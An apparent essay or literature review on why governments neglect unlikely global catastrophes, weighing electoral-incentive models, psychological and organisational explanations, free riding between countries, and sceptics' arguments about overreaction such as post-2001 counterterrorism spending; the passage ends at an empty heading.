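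Honest politicians expect voters to punish them for building walls, so those who want to keep their jobs stop, even when the danger is serious. Corrupt politicians who value office more than the building contract also stop, so that they appear honest. Voters know that some necessary walls are missing, but they re-elect the incumbents because a challenger would face the same pressures and build no more. In Gailmard and Patty's model, too, voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

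The argument depends on voters not knowing whether the danger is serious. If a scientific body that they trusted announced that it was, honest and corrupt politicians would both build a wall, so building one would no longer be evidence of corruption. Voters would again put the chance that the builder was corrupt at 20%. The argument also fails if politicians cannot profit from the spending, for example because an independent auditor checks every contract.

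In *Climate Games* (2024), Andrews, Delton and Kline tested whether people respond to a leader's chance to profit. In their experiment, four players faced an imaginary flood that would wipe out their real money unless they jointly paid for a levee. Only a fifth player, the leader, knew the levee's cost, which was between 80 and 400 tokens. The leader announced a figure, true or false, and the others decided how much to pay. In one version, the leader had no reason to lie. In the other, the leader kept a quarter of anything the group paid beyond the true cost.

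When the leader announced the maximum of 400 tokens, 32% of players believed it if the leader had no reason to lie, and 20% if the leader did. Players who distrusted the leader's incentives were also less likely to pay their share when the announced cost was high. So people notice the incentive, as Gailmard and Patty's argument requires. But two thirds of players doubted the highest figure even when the leader gained nothing by lying, so corruption can explain only some of the distrust. The stakes were also small, at most $27.

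Evidence from outside the laboratory gives the model less support. Hartmann surveyed voters in southern Malawi and found that they expected prevention to work less well than relief, but he found no sign that corruption explained their doubts. However, the region floods almost every year, so people there know the danger well. Voters know far less about the chance of an engineered pandemic, so in that respect the model fits global catastrophes better than floods.

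An explanation based on corruption fits less well when prevention requires a rule instead of spending. A ban on dangerous experiments involves no large construction contract, so a corrupt politician would have little to gain from it. If governments are as reluctant to pass such bans as they are to spend money on prevention, something else must explain the reluctance.

### Leaders who fear both disasters and false alarms

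*To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models an incumbent who cares only about re-election. Corruption plays no part in the model. Voters throw her out if she does nothing and disaster strikes, but they also throw her out for wasting money if she takes precautions and they later learn that these were unnecessary.

In Fishman and Klunover's model, a competent incumbent knows the true probability of a disaster, while an incompetent one knows only the average probability for dangers of that kind. Voters cannot tell which sort of leader they have. If the incumbent acts, the disaster never happens, and people may never find out whether it would have. Sometimes the truth does come out, as when a floodgate lets a little harmless water through, which proves that the flood was real.

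Suppose voters are backward-looking, which here means that they ask only whether the decision looks right on election day. An incumbent who does nothing keeps her job if there is no disaster, so her chance is 1 − r. If she acts, she is safe as long as the truth stays hidden, because voters then give her the benefit of the doubt. If the truth comes out, she is safe only if the danger was real. Her chance is therefore y + (1 − y)r, and she acts if

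y + (1 − y)r > 1 − r, which simplifies to r > (1 − y)/(2 − y).

If voters always learn when a precaution was needless, she acts only against dangers that are more than 50% likely. If they learn this half the time, the threshold is 33%, and if they learn it one time in ten, it is about 9%. The catastrophe with a 0.1% yearly chance has only a 0.4% chance of happening during her term, so she will guard against it only if the chance that voters learn the precaution was needless is below about 0.4%. This condition is hard to meet for an asteroid, because astronomers can usually work out whether it would have hit.

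These thresholds don't depend on what the precaution is worth. Fishman and Klunover set its cost so that voters benefit from it if r is above the average for such dangers. Suppose that average is 10%. If the truth always comes out, the incumbent ignores a 30% danger that she should prevent. If the truth almost never comes out (y is 99%), she acts against a 5% danger that she should leave alone. The same incentives can therefore produce neglect or overreaction.

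Voters cannot see what would have happened without a precaution. Healy and Malhotra treat this as a reason for leaders to avoid prevention, but in Fishman and Klunover's model it protects leaders who act, because nobody can prove them wrong. The two views differ over what voters do when they cannot tell whether a precaution was needed. Fishman and Klunover show that voters who are hostile to precautions may not give leaders the benefit of the doubt. The probability of disaster at which a leader will act can then rise to 1/(2 − y). With y at 90%, the leader would act only if disaster was at least 91% likely.

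Suppose voters are forward-looking and also ask what a decision reveals about a leader's competence. Say half of all incumbents are competent, and the incompetent ones always take precautions because they can't judge the danger. Competent leaders take precautions only when the danger is high, perhaps 30% of the time. Only about 23% of the leaders who act are then competent, so voters prefer a challenger. To avoid being judged incompetent, all leaders stop acting. If incompetent leaders instead never acted, inaction would look bad whenever competent leaders sometimes acted. Fishman and Klunover prove that in the only stable outcomes, either every leader takes precautions or none does, whatever the danger. Competent leaders ignore what they know, and voters are worse off on average than if they had only looked back.

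Several of the assumptions are fragile. A leader in her final term has no re-election to protect. If a trusted agency published the true probability, voters could judge the decision by the odds instead of the outcome, and her competence would no longer be hidden from them. The assumption that a leader always loses her job after a disaster is also too strong, because *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* cites several studies in which voters rewarded visible crisis management. If good relief work saves her job half the time, she has less reason to prevent a disaster, and with y at 50% her threshold for acting rises from 33% to 50%. There might be no election after a global catastrophe, so the threat of losing one is weakest for the worst events.

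Voters in these models can behave badly even when they are rational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that rational voters may also change their vote after a disaster that no leader could have prevented, because the disaster gives them a chance to learn something about the incumbent. A shift in votes after a flood therefore doesn't prove that voters blame leaders for the weather.

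### Governments that face no elections

If elections cause the neglect, dictatorships and permanent officials ought to do better. But a dictator who rules for thirty years still has a 97% chance of never facing an event with a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and a civil servant with a forty-year career has a 96% chance. Longer service barely changes the odds, so the four-year calculation applies to human careers in general and not just to terms of office.

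Company managers have the same problem. In a passage in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the researcher John Downer writes that managers stay in their posts for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. Posner and the Cambridge researchers Recchia and Belfield add causes that have little to do with voters, such as officials' limited attention and poor incentives inside bureaucracies.

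Britain's preparations for Covid-19 are mixed evidence for this view. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* found that it was outdated and that nobody had properly tested it. The Irish Times' *British public let down by flawed planning for Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2024) reported that the inquiry blamed the civil service as well as governments. Civil servants keep their jobs when governments change, so elections did not threaten them directly. But they worked for ministers who did face elections and could have asked for a better plan.

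Comparisons between countries give little support to the idea that governments plan further ahead when they don't face elections. In *Have autocrats governed for the long term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple used outcomes in more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019 to estimate how much governments cared about their people's long-term welfare. Democracies scored higher on average, but the measure covers development in general, so it is only weak evidence about how governments treat rare catastrophes.

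Some causes of neglect would affect any decision-maker, elected or not. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the risk of extinction itself makes societies impatient, because an investment is worth less if nobody may be left to enjoy it. The chance that people will still be around to benefit from an investment in fifty years is 95% if the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, but only 36% if the yearly risk is 2%. Societies may therefore invest less in safety when the world is more dangerous. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the effect is far too small to explain much neglect, so the argument matters mainly for people who think extinction is fairly likely.

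The neglect of global catastrophes is therefore not evidence for the electoral theory by itself, though the theory could still be right, since neglect can have one cause in a democracy and another in a dictatorship. Comparing governments that have strong reasons to protect the public with those that have weak ones is more informative. Keefer and colleagues examined earthquake deaths from 1960 to 2005 and found that, at any given level of earthquake risk, mortality was higher in young democracies than in old ones, and higher in autocracies with weakly organised ruling parties than in those with well-organised ones. An established party can outlast its leaders and has a reputation to protect, so it may have a reason to enforce building codes where a single ruler would not. But earthquakes are frequent enough in some countries for a party to see the results. Even a party that expected to govern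 for fifty years would have only a 5% chance of facing a catastrophe with a 0.1% annual probability.

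## The view that psychology and the organisation of government explain the neglect

Elections can't be the whole explanation if dictators and career civil servants also neglect rare catastrophes. The main rival account comes from Jonathan Wiener, who worked on environmental policy in the White House before he taught law at Duke University. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) adapts the older idea of the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource such as a fishery each gain by taking more and together ruin it.

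Wiener had already used the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" in a 2005 review of Posner's book *Catastrophe*, where he explained why rare disasters are harder to manage than fisheries. Overfishing gives a warning, because fish become scarce and prices rise, and many societies have used that warning to agree on limits. A sudden catastrophe may give no warning, so people cannot learn from experience. Wiener thinks this inability to learn is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is.

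He blames the neglect on three mechanisms, all of which could operate in a country without elections. The "unavailability heuristic" leads people to discount what they have never experienced. "Mass numbing" reduces their concern for each victim as the number of victims grows. "Underdeterrence" means that the threat of legal liability cannot restrain someone whose mistake would do more harm than anyone could pay for, or would destroy the courts.

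### Dangers that nobody remembers

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008) notes that more English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the opposite because words that begin with R are easier to recall. A danger with no examples in living memory will seem even rarer than one whose examples are merely hard to recall.

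Someone who judges risks only by sixty years of memory will probably treat an event with a 0.1% yearly chance as impossible, because it has a 94% chance of not happening in that time. If it did happen once, they would put the yearly chance at 1 in 60, about seventeen times too high. With local dangers, experience varies from place to place. Among 1,000 towns that each face a 0.1% yearly chance of a terrible flood, about 58 will have had one within sixty years, and their residents can warn everyone else. After sixty years without a global catastrophe, no town has residents who can warn others from experience in that period.

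Research on ordinary disasters partly supports this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says behavioural economists widely accept that people buy too little insurance against unlikely but severe losses. It adds that people who worry more pay attention to smaller risks. *High impact low probability events*, a research review, reports that homeowners in flood-prone areas often go without insurance and that building owners take earthquake precautions less seriously than engineers do. If people underestimate these dangers even though they usually know of a past flood or earthquake, they might underestimate unprecedented ones even more.

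But Yudkowsky cites a 1978 study in which people severely overestimated how often rare causes of death occur, and Wiener's own review of Posner mentions research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others which found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare ones that they dread. One way to reconcile these findings is that people hear about some rare dangers constantly. Nuclear war has been in the news and in films for decades, so unavailability explains the neglect of supervolcanoes better than the neglect of nuclear weapons. However, Wiener thinks Hollywood's asteroid collisions make that danger look silly.

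### Whether concern fades as the number of victims grows

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, compare concern for victims with the way people see light. In some studies, a light four times as intense as another looks only twice as bright. Psychologists describe this with a power function:

ψ = kφᵝ

Here φ is the actual quantity, ψ is how large it feels, and k is a constant. If β is below 1, each addition feels smaller than the last. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study in which people judged the death tolls of wars, and β was 0.32. At that value, a thousand times as many deaths feel only about nine times as bad.

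This could produce a lot of neglect. If the 80 million deaths in the earlier worked example feel only nine times as bad as the 80,000 on the roads, someone who multiplies that feeling by the 0.1% probability will give the catastrophe 0.9% of the weight of the road deaths, although the expected losses are equal. But the estimate of β depends heavily on how the tolls are presented. When the researchers gave the same tolls as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, β rose to 0.99, which means that responses were almost exactly proportional to the number of deaths.

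In one of their own experiments, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugees dying of a water-borne disease. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. In a camp of 11,000 refugees, it would meet another 45% of the need for clean water, but in a camp of 250,000 it would meet only another 2%. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They chose to send the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. These figures leave out the 17% of students who mistakenly thought the plane would save many more people in a small camp.

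In another experiment, 54 students compared unrelated projects on roads and jobs with programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees. They slightly favoured the refugee programme if it served a small camp, but not if it served a large one.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the two experiments with 4,799 participants in the United States and Britain, with mixed results. They replicated the plane result both times, although one repeat found an effect less than half the original size. They failed to replicate the result of the comparison with roads and jobs in all three attempts, and participants leaned towards the large camp instead.

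People's choices may depend heavily on how the options are presented. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked a third group how many lives a $10 million treatment would have to save to deserve funding. When participants considered one disease at a time, 65% required treatments for deadlier diseases to save more lives. But when the same people ranked three treatments side by side, only 16% ranked them by the share of patients saved, from largest to smallest.

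Even where the effect is real, it concerns the *share* of victims saved. Deflecting an asteroid saves everyone it would have killed, so people who care about shares should favour it. The experiment is more relevant to measures that would help only a small share of the victims, such as a food reserve for 10 million people in a famine that threatens billions.

Experiments on charitable giving test the effect of the number of victims more directly. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, concluded that compassion may begin to decline with the second person in danger. Later tests have mostly not supported this. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a well-known 2005 experiment with 1,835 Americans. Participants read about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless somebody raised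 $500,000 for a drug, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. The original had found that a picture and a name increased donations for a single child but not for a group. The repeat found no such effect. In a separate experiment, *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* found more compassion for eight children than for one.

The claim that large groups get less sympathy in total looks wrong, but the evidence still supports a weaker claim, that sympathy does not grow in proportion to the size of the group. Majumder and colleagues found no reliable difference between what people offered for one child and for eight, even though the same $500,000 would save eight times as many lives. The amount offered per child therefore fell by roughly seven eighths. No real money was at stake, though, and going from one victim to eight is very different from going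 from 80 million to eight billion.

Officials also respond weakly to scale. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked American officials how much they would pay for hypothetical programmes that varied in how many people they reached, what they achieved and how long the effects lasted. According to OES, the government evaluation office that ran the survey, 191 employees of 22 agencies took part. Officials would pay only about 3.3% more for a programme with 10% more impact, and members of the public 2.1% more. Showing programmes side by side, or combining their effects into one figure, made both groups noticeably more sensitive to impact. Only 13% of the officials contacted took part, and the programmes had nothing to do with catastrophes. But the officials were career employees who didn't have to win votes, so elections can't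 easily explain their answers.

### Damages that nobody could pay

A firm that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful. That reason weakens if the damage would far exceed what the firm owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a process with a 0.01% chance each year of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A court can take only what the firm has, so the firm's own expected loss is $100,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the risk for $10 million a year would cut society's expected loss by $500 million a year, but the firm's by only $50,000.

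The Institute for Law & AI makes this argument about AI companies and proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Suppose the firm in the example has a 10% chance each year of such a near miss. To make the firm bear the full expected harm, a court would have to award $10 billion each time, ten times what the firm owns. But even a $1 billion award would raise the firm's expected loss to about $100 million a year. If the safeguard also halved the number of near misses, it would then be worth $10 million to the firm.

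Lawsuits can also discourage people who are trying to reduce a risk. *Litigating Catastrophe* argues that it matters whether a lawsuit targets them or the people who created the risk, and finds that some wildfire litigation probably makes society more fragile.

Underdeterrence is a good explanation of why a laboratory or company might take too little care, but a much weaker one of why governments neglect catastrophic risks. No one is legally liable for an asteroid strike, so the weakness of the courts can't explain why a government fails to look for asteroids. That weakness could explain why governments neglect man-made dangers if legislators wrongly assume that the courts are dealing with them.

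### Whether experts worry more than the public

The public often worries more than experts do about familiar, frightening dangers. Wiener argues that the reverse is true of rare catastrophes, because experts study the evidence while everyone else relies on experience. If so, a government that follows public opinion will do too little about them.

The best test so far only partly supports Wiener. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people online in the United States and China. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. An earlier survey of 80 experts on extinction risk found a median of 6%. These probability estimates show little sign of the gap that Wiener describes. However, the public's answers depend heavily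 on the wording of the question, and in an older study only 3% of people expected extinction within a hundred years.

The gap is clearer when people have to set priorities. Americans ranked extinction risk sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. In another of the surveys, the typical American said extinction would need to be 30% likely this century to deserve first place. Coleman and colleagues note that many experts would give it first place at a far lower probability. Still, Americans wanted the world to spend more on reducing extinction risk than they thought it did. Their median answer was that it should spend 11% of its income, and they guessed that it spends 2%.

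Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, including an example of an unlikely but deadly volcanic eruption. They gave extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did, and thought it less likely, with a median estimate of 5% compared with 12%.

People may also differ from experts in what they value. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked Britons to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Of those who ranked the outcomes in that order, only 23% thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. Numbing doesn't explain this, because the first step kills four times as many people as the second. When the researchers reminded participants that survivors could go on to a long future, the figure rose to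 50%. Most people seem to count the deaths but not the loss of future generations, which is a defensible moral view. It would lower the priority of extinction, but it gives no reason to neglect a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions.

### Risks that belong to no department

Organisations can neglect a danger even if everyone in them thinks clearly about it. After the financial crisis of 2008, Queen Elizabeth asked why nobody had seen it coming. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* quotes a reply from members of the British Academy, who wrote that many bright people had failed to understand "the risks to the system as a whole". Governments can fail in the same way when no single department is responsible for a danger, as is often the case with fragile food supplies.

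Officials also have to answer for their current duties. Suppose a health director moves $100 million from routine surgery to a stockpile of masks. At the next annual review, the director will have to explain longer waiting lists and masks that nobody has needed. This is true whether or not the reviewer is elected.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that self-interest and bias can lead agencies to misjudge catastrophic risks. It adds that politicians could correct these errors but probably won't, because their own incentives are short-term.

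Sometimes one part of an organisation knows about a danger and another part suppresses the warning. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes a study of more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters, in which such concealment was a common cause. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that damage to its seals increased sharply in the cold, but managers launched it at 2°C anyway. None of these disasters was global. And because the study covered only disasters, it doesn't show how often organisations ignore warnings without a disaster following.

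Business managers, who face no voters, also tend to ignore rare events, according to a 1987 study cited in *Double Whammy* (2013), a paper on failed computer projects. But the paper also cites an experiment in which 44% of managers became more cautious once a loss could ruin them. After the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, some firms reassessed their rare risks by asking whether an event threatened the company's survival, whether senior managers cared about it, and whether the company could afford a remedy. A global catastrophe would clearly threaten a company's survival, but hardly any organisation could afford to prevent one alone.

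### Countries that wait for others to pay

Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose ten equal countries can each spend $10 billion to prevent a catastrophe, and each contribution avoids $3 billion of expected harm in each country. A contribution is then worth $30 billion to the world but only $3 billion to the country that makes it.

| What the other nine do | Net gain if the tenth country pays | Net gain if it doesn't |
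|---|---|---|
| None of them pays | −$7 billion | $0 |
| All of them pay | $20 billion | $27 billion |

Each country is $7 billion better off if it doesn't pay, whatever the others do. So no country pays, and each misses the $20 billion it would have gained if all ten had paid. This outcome requires no psychological error, and a well-informed dictator who cared only about the national interest would also choose not to pay.

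The result changes if the countries are unequal. A country that received half of the $30 billion would gain $15 billion by spending $10 billion, so it would pay even if no other country did. Free riding is therefore a weaker excuse for a large, rich country, especially when the measure is cheap, such as a telescope that finds asteroids.

Governments also sometimes overcome the problem by treaty. Wiener's 2005 review cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The economist Mancur Olson's theory predicted that countries would fail to provide such shared benefits, so Wiener concludes that either the theory is wrong or special interests were behind the treaty. The law professor Lerner is more doubtful about international solutions, arguing that their supporters overstate the benefits and understate the costs of working together, and that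 catastrophic threats are too diverse for one general answer.

### What policymakers say

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams asked 16 people involved in policy on AI or biotechnology why governance falls short. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. Some interviewees were civil servants who worked for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission. Others came from companies and civil society groups. Nathan and Hyams sorted the answers into four themes.

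The theme called scepticism is a widespread belief that existing arrangements are inadequate and that governments act only after a disaster. In late 2019, a senior epidemiologist who had advised governments pointed out that the United States had rethought its homeland security only after 11 September 2001. The epidemiologist feared that the world would likewise wait for a pandemic before acting, and Covid-19 arrived within months.

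Realism covers the political obstacles. One international civil servant said staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization have little incentive to look at risk, because they respond to the mandates of member states, the daily news and agencies that compete with them for budgets. Another interviewee blamed lack of time and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". A health-security expert said governments would put their own citizens first in a crisis because they would be "skewered" otherwise. That sounds like an electoral motive, so the interviews don't neatly separate the two accounts.

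Nathan and Hyams describe how individuals can still influence policy. One interviewee persuaded a congressional aide to alter a few words in a directive. The change sent a significant sum to ethics research, although the member of Congress didn't really care about the subject. Vocabulary also matters, because a finance ministry will ask a health ministry what return it gets on "preparedness", and budget officials have no standard definition of it. One interviewee thought the term "global catastrophic risk" itself scares senior leaders.

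The last theme is optimism about governance outside government, through scientific standards, codes of conduct, research funders and investors. But one director of a non-governmental organisation warned that strict rules in one country may drive companies to a country without them, which is another example of free riding.

Nathan and Hyams conclude that governments neglect some of these risks almost by accident, because no part of government is clearly responsible for them and officials are short of time. Better procedures could fix that, but Nathan and Hyams expect neglect that results from elections, or from economic and military competition, to be much harder to fix.

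The study cannot show how common these opinions are, and Nathan and Hyams don't claim that it can. They started with trusted contacts and asked them for further introductions, which helped them reach senior people but may have produced a group with similar views. People who work on a danger may also be more likely than others to think it is neglected. The interviewees named no new individual-level obstacles, but this is weak evidence against Wiener's view, because people seldom notice their own biases.

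### How its predictions differ from those of the electoral view

If psychology and organisation cause the neglect, it should persist among officials who never face voters. American civil servants respond weakly to a programme's impact, which is consistent with this, but most civil servants answer to elected politicians. Bodies with their own budgets and long terms of office would provide better tests. If they prepared for rare catastrophes much better than ministries did, the electoral view would look stronger.

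Neglect should also ease after a vivid event, because people then have an example to remember. They may even overreact. On the simplest electoral view, such an event should mainly increase spending on disaster relief, since voters still can't see what prevention achieves. But politicians would also spend more on prevention if frightened voters demanded it, so a general rise in spending wouldn't show which explanation is right. The psychological explanation would have better support if officials with no voters to please also did more about prevention.

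The rival account combines causes that lead to different predictions. If the problem is memory, a pandemic should increase spending on pandemics but not on asteroids, and the increase should fade as people forget. If the problem is that risks fall between departments, giving one office clear responsibility should help even without a disaster. A vivid event would do little about free riding unless it convinced governments that their own share of the harm was large enough to justify paying alone, or persuaded them to sign a treaty that made everyone pay.

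## The view that governments already do enough, or overreact

The electoral and psychological accounts both assume that governments do too little about unlikely disasters, which sceptics dispute. Some think governments spend far too much on unlikely harms, and others think the money would do more good elsewhere. A third group argues that governments should not base policy on very small, poorly grounded probabilities at all. These arguments are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others.

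### Fear that ignores the odds

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that frightened people do this and then demand that governments act against remote dangers. Someone who neglects probability may know that a plane crash is very unlikely and still refuse to fly, unlike someone misled by the availability heuristic, who thinks a crash is likely.

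His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary risk. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, it was $7 at a 1% chance and only $10 at 99%.

Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, making the risk ten times higher raised the average offer by 173%, from $71 to $194. When he described it in gruesome terms, the offer rose by 81%, from $133 to $241. The smaller increase fits his theory, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

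There is also some doubt about the paper that reported the shock experiment. *Many Labs 2*, by Klein, Vianello and colleagues, retested 28 published findings, including one from that paper, with 15,305 participants. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure, with a very small effect in the opposite direction. But the attempt tested whether people find emotionally attractive prizes more appealing when winning them is uncertain. It didn't involve shocks, so it weakens the general theory more than it weakens the shock result.

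Broader evidence supports the claim that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, even when they are not frightened. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay about the same to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures, and few people know what such a figure means by itself. If voters respond the same way, they could push a government to spend as much on the smallest of these risks as on one a hundred times larger.

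### What counterterrorism spending would have to prevent

The sceptics' best example is American spending on security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculated that by 2009 American governments were spending $75 billion a year more than before the attacks. Federal security programmes accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion. The figure leaves out private security, delays at airports, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

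Mueller and Stewart measured the benefit of this spending as a product:

benefit = probability of a successful attack × loss from the attack × reduction in risk

They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by half, and that the new spending removed another 45% of the original risk. They considered this generous. The spending pays for itself when the benefit equals $75 billion, so the number of attacks that would have to be on the way each year is

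$75 billion ÷ (loss per attack × 0.45).

| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A high estimate for a small successful attack | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005, at most | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About one a year |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb in Manhattan | One every 30 years |

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart show that if the spending reduced the risk by only 10%, the first figure would rise to 7,500 attacks a year. The danger to any one person was also very small. Mueller and Stewart put an American's yearly chance of being killed by a terrorist at 1 in 3.5 million. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2022) puts it at about 1 in 4 million, even with the 2001 attacks included.

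Some of the waste came from poor arithmetic. The Department of Homeland Security often scored possible targets by giving up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then adding the two. A monument with no chance of being attacked could therefore score 70 for consequences and rank above a bridge that scored 40 for consequences and 20 for likelihood.

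The break-even table treats each size of attack separately, but the same spending guards against all of them. Suppose that without the new spending the United States would face ten $100 million attacks a year, a 5% yearly chance of a $200 billion attack, and a 0.5% yearly chance of a $5 trillion nuclear attack. The expected yearly losses would be $1 billion, $10 billion and $25 billion, or $36 billion in all. Preventing 45% of those losses would be worth about $16 billion a year, still far less than $75 billion.

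The spending may also have reassured people. Sunstein points out that fear is a harm, so a precaution that calms people can be worthwhile even if it barely changes the risk. But to close the $59 billion gap, the reassurance would have to be worth nearly $200 a year to each of about 300 million Americans. Mueller and Stewart think officials did more to frighten people than to calm them. In 2004, for example, the attorney general announced that al-Qaeda's arrangements for another attack on the United States were 90% complete, but no such attack followed.

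This case doesn't fit the electoral theory of neglect well, because politicians spent heavily on prevention. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who observed that a politician who backs more security can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, the measures worked, and if one does, the country needed more of them. By the same reasoning, a politician who wants to spend less can never be proved right. But the pressure may be weaker than politicians think. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them, and he won re-election the year after the attack. Britain spends proportionately less than half as much on domestic security as the United States, and its politicians don't seem to suffer for it.

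People can overreact to terrorism and still neglect other dangers, as Sunstein's theory implies. Those who ignore probability may also treat a real risk as if it did not exist. In insurance experiments, people paid little or nothing to insure against risks below a certain level, and much more than the expected loss for risks above it. People are likely to overreact to attacks they have watched on television, and may ignore an unfamiliar danger. Sunstein's article *Worst-Case Scenarios* treats hysteria and neglect as twin problems, and suggests that vivid reminders of past disasters can correct neglect.

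Both errors can occur within one budget. In the example with three sizes of attack, the nuclear bomb accounts for about 70% of the expected loss, but Mueller and Stewart say the vast majority of the money went toward far smaller threats. They add that anyone worried about a nuclear attack should spend specifically on preventing one. Their figures are good evidence against the claim that governments neglect unlikely harms in general. They are much weaker evidence about global catastrophes, since even a nuclear bomb in Manhattan would destroy only part of one city.

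### Better-known uses for the money

Even worthwhile prevention has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the money. Mueller and Stewart cite a panel of experts who estimated that $2 billion spent on immunisation and child nutrition could save 1.5 million lives, or about one for every $1,300. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) cites a more cautious estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell, that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria.

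The programme in the earlier example costs $1 billion a year and halves a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe. If it saves 40,000 lives a year in expectation, each one costs $25,000. The same money spent on bed nets would save 200,000 lives at GiveWell's price. Researchers can also check whether fewer people die of malaria, but they can't observe whether the risk of catastrophe has halved. If the programme cut that risk by a twentieth instead of half, each expected life saved would cost $250,000.

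This argument is strong for a donor who can send money anywhere. It is weaker for a national treasury, because almost everything a rich country spends on its own citizens' safety also compares poorly with bed nets. A government that rejects a pandemic programme will probably not give the money to malaria clinics abroad. The programme should be compared with whatever it would displace, and that comparison depends on measured returns. At $200 million a year, a programme that halved the risk would match the bed nets.

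### False alarms and harmful precautions

False alarms are hard to avoid when events are rare. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a warning system that detects every one but gives a false alarm in 1% of the other years would give about ten correct warnings and a hundred false ones over 10,000 years. People who have closed their businesses for nothing may not do so again, even when the warning is correct.

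The United States had an expensive false alarm in 1976. A new strain of swine influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. The government halted the campaign that December after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases.

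The absence of a pandemic doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. Suppose officials had good reason to see a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans. The expected loss was then 10,000 deaths, and preventing even a tenth of them would have justified a vaccine that harmed 400 people. But the government could instead have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus began to spread. That would have kept open the kind of option that Sunstein recommends for irreversible harms, but influenza might have spread faster than doctors could vaccinate people.

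Precautions can also move people from a small danger to a larger one. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that slower and costlier airport security leads many passengers on short routes to drive instead, causing at least 500 extra road deaths a year. By comparison, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones in the years after 2001. Those figures leave out any deaths that the security measures prevented, but the measures would have to save at least 500 people a year to make up for the road deaths.

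Governments' attention is also limited, so overreacting to one danger may lead them to neglect another. Mueller and Stewart suggest that the Department of Homeland Security might have reduced the damage from Hurricane Katrina if it had focused less on terrorism, although they don't estimate by how much.

These side effects vary greatly between measures. A telescope that looks for asteroids endangers almost nobody, while research on dangerous viruses could start the pandemic it is meant to prevent. Governments therefore need to assess each measure separately, and possible side effects do not justify rejecting prevention in general.

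### Tiny chances of enormous losses

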